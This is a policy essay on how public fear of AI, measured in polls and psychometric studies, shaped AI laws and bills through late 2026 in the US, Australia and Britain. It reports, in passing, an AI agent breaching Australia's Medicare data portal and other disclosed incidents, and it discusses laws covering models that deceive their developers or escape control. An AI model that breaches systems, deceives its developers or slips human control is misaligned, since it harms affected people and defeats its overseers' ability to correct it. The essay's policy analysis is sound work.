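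Concern about AI is growing faster among liberals than among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov surveys people who sign up for its panel, so the trend is more informative than the exact levels. Another YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

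Kahan's theory that people judge risks by their values would predict a split like this once a technology becomes a political symbol. So far, the split over AI is much smaller than the one over guns. Majorities of both Republicans (54 percent) and Democrats (76 percent) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

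In most other countries people are more hopeful. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) also found Chinese participants more optimistic than Germans, but its samples were small (60 and 52 people) and not random.

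Unfamiliarity does not explain these differences. People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If people feared AI mainly because it was new to them, we would expect the opposite. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so this does not show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

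### What do they vote on?

Someone can tell pollsters that AI is dangerous and otherwise never think about it, so election surveys are a better guide to what is on voters' minds. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters in the November midterms called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration, war and AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led the priorities in a Gallup poll shortly before the election.

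Such polls usually give voters a list of issues, so they don't fully show what people would mention unprompted. Some voters who chose the economy may also have been thinking of jobs lost to AI. Still, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, while at most 3 in 10 voted mainly on anything besides the economy and democracy. That gap is too large for a difference in wording to explain.

AI had a more visible effect on local politics, through the data centers that run it. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Exit polls in November again found large majorities against data centers (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

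Much of this opposition seems to concern money and electricity. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of respondents supported a local data center and 28 percent opposed one. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The biggest concern was higher electricity costs for 29 percent, blackouts for 24 percent and job losses for 21 percent. This poll found far less initial opposition than Gallup did, perhaps because about a third of its respondents took neither side. It doesn't show how many people oppose a data center because they dislike what it is for.

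As with toxic waste in the 1980s, more people see job losses from AI as a national problem than as a personal threat. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten people thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, though that share had risen seven percentage points in a year. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who could already picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate near him.

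### Misuse, loss of control and jobs

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52 percent may include people who fear a catastrophe, since a terrorist could cause one by using AI to design a pathogen, without any loss of human control. Respondents also had to choose one answer, so the poll can't show how many feared both. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

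People give similar weight to very different goals when they don't have to choose between them. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm. About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. A legislator could cite this poll to support a bill on dangerous models or one on layoffs, but would learn little from it about which to pass first.

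### Rating 71 possible futures

The psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on the same scales, allows a more detailed comparison. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The table shows the average ratings for some of these scenarios, converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

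| In ten years, AI … | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 | 68 | 91 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 65 | 56 | 61 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 | 24 | 40 |
| administers justice | 65 | 40 | −29 | −6 |
| decides on hiring and firing | 58 | 56 | 25 | 55 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 44 | 18 | −24 |
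| writes news independently | 50 | 70 | 56 | 81 |
| destroys many jobs | 49 | 46 | 46 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −20 | −76 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | −11 | 69 | 60 |
| teaches students | 27 | 4 | 24 | 67 |

Both groups rated criminal misuse the riskiest of the 71 scenarios. The public ranked loss of human control eighth, and the experts ranked it lower. Averaged over all the scenarios, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). They saw much less risk than the public did in self-driving cars, but more in AI that writes the news or favors certain groups of people.

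The two groups disagreed most about likelihood. The public thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts thought it unlikely. The experts also thought AI was far less likely to destroy humanity in that time than the public did, though even the public rated this below the midpoint. The groups were otherwise close, and they largely agreed about which futures would be better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their ratings of the scenarios' overall value.

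The expert figures are imprecise. If 119 experts each rated 15 of 71 scenarios, each scenario got only about 25 expert ratings. The experts' risk ratings had a standard deviation of about 63 points, so the margin of error for a single scenario is roughly

2 × 63 / √25 = 25 points.

The 13-point gap in the perceived risk of losing control could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 47-point gap for self-driving cars almost certainly is not. The label "expert" is also generous, since more than half of the 119 described themselves as well-informed or as having only basic knowledge of AI. Most worked in Germany, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and published email addresses, so they may not represent AI researchers in general, let alone those who build frontier models.

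The public's ratings are good evidence that surveillance and crime bother people, but poor evidence that people consider those dangers worse than extinction. People rated the overall value of AI destroying humanity at −43, slightly better than AI deciding whom to hire and fire (−46) and much better than criminal misuse (−66). Experts rated the destruction of humanity at −81. The low probability of extinction can't explain the public's rating, because the question told people to assume that the scenario had come true. People probably gave quick reactions to short phrases, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge, and may not have taken the most extreme ones seriously.

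### What makes people want regulation?

Members of the public who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). The link was much weaker among experts (−0.30), who more often considered AI both dangerous and valuable. This matters for regulation because a rule can deprive people of a technology's benefits. Someone who thinks a risky technology is useless will see little to lose by banning it. If they have underestimated its benefits, they may support a rule that does more harm than good, even if they are right about the danger.

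Perceived benefits also influenced people's overall judgment of AI about twice as much as perceived risks among the public, and about three times as much among the experts. Some of the hostility to AI may therefore come from people who can't see what they would gain from it. Tamilla Triantoro, a business analytics professor who worked on the September poll, drew a similar conclusion, that "the industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI", according to Quinnipiac University.

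Support for restricting AI is also linked to trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans to study who supported slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both measures, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support them. These are correlations, so they do not show that reassuring people about AI companies would make them oppose regulation.

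By that account, Americans in 2026 had strong reasons both to want regulation and to doubt that it would work. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. Distrust of the companies seems to have had more influence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

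None of these questions asked which safety standards would work, so the answers cannot help a legislator choose among remedies.

### Which experts?

Comparing the fears of the public and AI experts has some value for everyday harms, but the experts' ranking is not necessarily the correct one. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 56 percent of the public but only 25 percent of about 1,000 AI experts were highly concerned about job losses. The figures were closer for AI giving people inaccurate information, at 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts. The gap on jobs does not make the public wrong, since people who study AI are not necessarily experts on the labor market and may be less exposed to losing their own work.

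There is no single expert view of catastrophic AI risk to compare public fears against. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent. They also worried about less extreme dangers, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most of the people invited did not respond, and those who did may have been more interested in these risks than their colleagues.

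These answers can be reconciled with those of the academics who considered the destruction of humanity so unlikely, because Brauner and colleagues asked only about the next ten years. Someone can think extinction very unlikely by the mid-2030s and still give it a 5 percent chance in the longer run.

Experts in forecasting also disagree with experts in AI. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. After months of debate, the two groups were hardly any closer. A rule that just breaks even if the risk is 3 percent would cost about eight times what it saved if the risk were 0.38 percent. All of these surveys predate the models of 2026, so the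 same people might answer differently now.

Anyone who claims that the public fears the wrong things therefore has to specify which experts they rely on, what those experts were asked and what period the forecasts cover. Even the lowest of these estimates, 0.38 percent, is far from negligible. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, it amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives, although a law could prevent only part of that loss.

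### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. On this view, people have a fixed amount of concern, so the more they worry about extinction, the less they worry about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance to avoid choosing a convenient analysis afterward. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its potential benefits. Everyone then answered questions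 about how concerned they were about various dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk to begin with, and they stayed that way. If people had a fixed amount of concern, an increase in one fear would have reduced another. The sample was large enough that a substantial drop would probably have shown up.

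This is strong evidence against the fixed budget as a description of how people feel after reading the news. It is weaker evidence about what happens over several years, because people in an experiment read a few headlines once, while newspapers choose every day which stories to leave out. Participants can also rate every danger as serious, whereas voters in the election polls can name only one issue as the most important. If AI's share rises in those polls, the share for something else must fall, even if nobody has stopped caring about it.

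A survey experiment also can't measure how lawmakers spend their time. If a committee has 20 days for hearings and spends 15 of them on chatbots and children, it has five left for everything else, however worried its members are about pandemics or loss of control. Its staff can draft only a limited number of bills, and a party may be willing to fight the industry over only one of them. But hearings on one danger can teach legislators about another, and a law that makes companies report serious incidents could help with both. To find out whether legislators trade one kind of protection for another, researchers would have to study their calendars, budgets and bills.

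The main conclusion of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment also addresses only whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But public alarm could misdirect regulation in the opposite way if legislators spent time on vivid present harms that they would otherwise have spent on catastrophic risk. That could happen even if people became more concerned about fraud and stayed just as afraid of extinction.

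## What have AI laws and bills been aimed at?

By December 2026, most American AI laws dealt with everyday uses of AI and familiar harms such as fake sexual images. A few dealt with catastrophic risk, mainly by making companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After AI companies disclosed a series of incidents that autumn, members of Congress proposed much stronger rules for frontier AI, but none had become law.

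### Counting the laws

In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only two state laws signed that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were mainly about catastrophic risks.

That figure exaggerates the neglect. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so one law there reaches them, while each state that wants to ban fake images must pass its own law. A law that sets up a study group also counts the same as one that fines companies, and city ordinances and executive orders aren't counted.

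Federal counts have similar gaps. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled in February by the law firm Steptoe, lists a bill to make federal officials disclose AI-generated content and another against using AI to impersonate people for fraud. It sorts bills by type of rule, so a bill about sports betting appears under restrictions on developers, and it doesn't show the size of each hazard. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

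The table sorts the main laws by the hazard they address instead.

| Law | Hazard | Size of the hazard | Remedy | Did public alarm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Sexual images published without consent | Common, seldom fatal | Prison terms, fast removal | Yes |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis | Few known deaths, many vulnerable users | Crisis referrals, reminders, lawsuits | Yes |
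| Local bans on data centers | Noise, water use, higher electricity bills | Frequent but local | No new construction | Yes |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk | Catastrophe | Enormous, with a disputed probability | Safety plans, incident reports, some testing | Partly, but experts' warnings mattered more |

### Deepfakes, chatbots and data centers

Deepfakes are realistic images, video or audio faked with AI. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and President Trump signed in May 2025. Under the act, anyone who publishes a sexual image of an adult without consent, whether real or fake, can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is three years if the image shows a minor. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid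 request.

Public alarm preceded this law, but the law is reasonably well aimed. It punishes the act that does the harm and shortens the time the picture stays online. Civil liberties groups objected that websites would delete lawful pictures to be safe. That is a drawback, but it doesn't mean the law targets the wrong hazard.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, followed lawsuits by parents whose teenage children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

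The known deaths are few, but the number of people at risk may be large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate doesn't show how many of them a chatbot harmed or helped, but a referral costs so little that it could pass the cost-benefit test even if it rarely worked.

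Either law would be misdirected only if it displaced something more important. That did not happen in California, where the legislature passed SB 243 and SB 53 in the same session and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them two weeks apart. But California has a full-time legislature with a large staff, and a state whose legislators meet for a few months a year might have had to choose between two such bills.

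Limits on data centers are a weaker response to catastrophic risk. In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year after residents protested against a proposed site. Such a ban can protect a town's water and electricity supply, but it hardly affects what AI systems companies can develop, because they can build their data centers elsewhere. A national pause could slow frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

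### What the laws on catastrophe require

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law therefore covers the hazards that worry experts on catastrophic risk. Its requirements for how companies address them are more modest, as a comparison with the New York and European rules shows.

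| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Any provider of such a model |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, assess and reduce risks, keep models secure |
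| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

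The European rules are the strictest of the three because they require companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. They also have the largest fines. For any company that SB 53 can fine, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue.

SB 53's supporters see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, explains the dilemma the law is meant to ease. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The California law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and gives officials some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

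A rule about catastrophe can pass the test p × L × r > C even if it achieves very little, because L is so large. Even the superforecasters' low estimate implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives by 2100, or 390,000 a year over 78 years. At $10 million a life, that is $3.9 trillion a year. A law that cost $1 billion a year would break even if it removed this fraction of the risk:

$1 billion / $3.9 trillion = 0.00026, or about 1 part in 3,900.

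If the superforecasters' figure were 100 times too high, the law would have to remove 1 part in 39. But r could also be zero, as with the warning signs around the chemical tanks, and then the law would prevent no harm, however large the hazard. A published framework reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. It might, since the company can be fined for breaking its own promises and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

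The duty to report incidents has a clearer weakness. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, with only minor direct effects. The same breach in California might not have been reportable. Ziosi and co-authors acknowledge that the state still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

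### Legislators had already turned to frontier AI

Lawmakers' proposals already addressed frontier risks before the alarm of autumn 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) traces a change in the Trump administration's stance to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, the administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and tried to override state safety laws. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House seems to have responded more to new evidence of what a model could do than to public fear.

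In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. Its definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state laws' in not requiring anyone to have suffered harm, but narrower in leaving out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

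The main objection to the draft was that it would override state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, state rules on companion chatbots would have survived, while three state laws on frontier developers could have been overridden. The draft therefore protected state rules on vivid harms better than state rules on catastrophe, though it offered a federal replacement for the rules on catastrophe. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

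On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft appeared, which is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would have let the government suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. It still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

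### What changed in the autumn

In September OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents elsewhere, and safety staff at both companies resigned. Congress was already agitated. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported growing support for a Senate bill. Five days later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own proposal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

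Early proposals ranged from Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" for AI to Sanders's ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators themselves expected none of these bills to advance. A kill switch is easy to picture, but it helps only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to use it. Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were under mounting pressure to act but far from agreeing on how.

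President Trump responded on September 29 with an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies had to use the new term in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Changing a name can't reduce any hazard, so the response was purely symbolic.

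More substantive measures accompanied Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Technology executives who met Trump signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The following week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By early December, the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An audit can find problems that a company has missed or hidden, but Congress has passed no law penalizing companies that ignore the deadline.

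### Three bills in Congress

The most serious proposals took longer to write. On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed within two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time, and Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

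| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Republican backers | None | None | One |

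The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. It would also let the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that with these powers CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

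These provisions address loss of control much more directly than a published safety plan does. Evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, since a dangerous model could do harm even at that stage. But most of the act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, that would be December 2028, and until then the main protection would be the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model.

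The FRONTIER Act allows the closest comparison of proposals before and after the alarm, because it exists in two versions with nearly the same target. The July bill overrode some state laws, which was a concession to industry, and had three Republican sponsors. The December bill leaves stronger state laws alone and has no Republican sponsors, although Trahan was still talking to Obernolte.

Other things besides public alarm changed between July and December. AI models improved, and Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which gave them less reason to compromise with Republicans over state laws. Beyer and Jacobs cited the incidents, but politicians naturally mention recent news when they announce a bill. The comparison supports only the conclusion that alarm probably made the American proposals stronger and more urgent but did not introduce their subject.

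### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's plans changed more. In July 2026, before the government knew about the breach, the Attorney-General's Department listed consumer protections as priorities: a legal duty for AI companies to design their products safely, stronger privacy law, and workplace safety. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists copyright, deepfakes and cybersecurity as other areas of possible reform. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government had also promised national AI standards that would build on its existing expectations of data centers.

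On November 10 ministers announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could impose large penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or were slow to report cybersecurity incidents. A review the government commissioned after the breach also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

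The breach appears to have served as a useful warning. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, and according to PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, it mattered mainly because it exposed how poorly prepared the country was. The proposed duty to report addresses a recent failure, since OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Independent checks could also reveal much greater dangers than a data portal breach.

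Some of the early reaction was less well aimed. In late September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws planned for 2027 might include mandatory reporting and stricter oversight of data centers. The breach had brought more scrutiny to the approval of new data centers. But an agent running in another country can break into an Australian database, so refusing to approve a data center in Sydney would not prevent a second breach.

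Australia has not yet passed the laws it announced, and under several of the 18 recommendations officials would only "consider" or "explore" an option. Australia can fine companies based in the United States for what they do in Australia, but it can't decide how they train their models.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain began by seeking an international agreement, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to pursue through the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. His plan was public by September 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve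 the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

Burnham's main concern was catastrophic risk. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. But the four aims contain no thresholds, tests or penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. The government is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

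The British rules closest to becoming law concern cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham promoted it after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers had apparently used AI tools. The bill does not yet cover government services, including that department, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

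The government also put £500 million toward testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. That money may do more to reduce catastrophic risk than the bill, depending on how much of it goes to testing.

### Strong proposals and weak laws

People who think alarm is working can point to Australia's new regulator and the three American bills. In Hashim's account, politicians moved within months from vague calls to do something to bills that address the risks. A year earlier, few people would have expected members of Congress to propose a limit on how quickly AI improves. The leading proposals in the autumn of 2026 were about dangerous models and human control. If dread naturally led lawmakers toward small, vivid harms, those proposals should have been about deepfakes and chatbots.

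Skeptics can answer that a bill protects nobody until it passes. Between September and early December, the American measures that took effect were a name change, a voluntary accord and a new body with uncertain powers. The strongest proposal had one Republican backer. The laws with firm prohibitions and wide support still dealt with sexual images and children, while those on catastrophe mainly required paperwork.

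Three months is too short to settle this. Congress passes only a few percent of the bills introduced, whatever their subject, and it passed no major safety reform after Three Mile Island. The skeptics' evidence shows that legislation is slow, which would be true even if lawmakers had chosen their targets perfectly. That evidence would be much stronger if the bills were still pending at the end of 2027 while Congress passed narrower ones.

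The strongest bill is also not necessarily the most useful. Suppose one bill would remove 20 percent of the risk and has a 5 percent chance of passing, while a weaker one would remove 5 percent and has a 25 percent chance. Their expected reductions in risk are

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 and 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125,

so the weaker bill is slightly better. These numbers are invented, and they leave out how the bills affect each other. A strong bill that fails can still make a moderate one look like a reasonable compromise. A weak law can also leave legislators feeling that they have dealt with the matter, which would make a stronger one harder to pass.

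### Lobbying

Industry pressure explains weak rules on frontier AI better than public fear does, since most Americans say they want companies to meet independent safety standards. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Several large AI companies and investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State legislators then shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of that controversy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

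New York's law followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the law close to SB 53. The month before she and the legislature agreed on those changes, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives, named its first target as Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, who was running for Congress.

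Companies that call for regulation also try to shape it. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies".

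Those figures match SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so Anthropic did not invent an unusually high bar. But California's law uses the threshold to determine which risks a company must write about, while the draft would use it to limit the government's power to act. Officials might have to show that 50 people were in danger before anyone knew what the model could do.

Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, which is a reasonable argument about what the bill should target. Some opponents sincerely doubted the risk. The public also shares some responsibility, because few people base their vote on AI. A governor who weakens a bill on frontier AI annoys voters only slightly, while companies and their investors remember it at the next election.

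### Do rules on smaller harms build capacity?

Laws about lesser dangers could still prepare a government for greater ones. A regulator that receives reports of small break-ins by AI agents learns who to call, what to ask and which companies answer honestly. The staff who investigate those cases can work on a serious one later. Australia's proposed reporting duty and Britain's cybersecurity bill could help in this way.

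Other laws build much less of this capacity. Officials who enforce a 48-hour deadline for removing pictures don't learn how to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A town council that rejects a data center learns about zoning and electricity prices. SB 243 falls in between, because lawsuits over chatbots may establish when a company is responsible for what its model does, and courts could apply that answer to larger harms.

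The strongest bills depend most on this kind of preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, since the agency would have to keep up with every new frontier model. The paper also argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favors the SAFE AI Act's approach over those of the other two bills, if Congress funds the evaluators.

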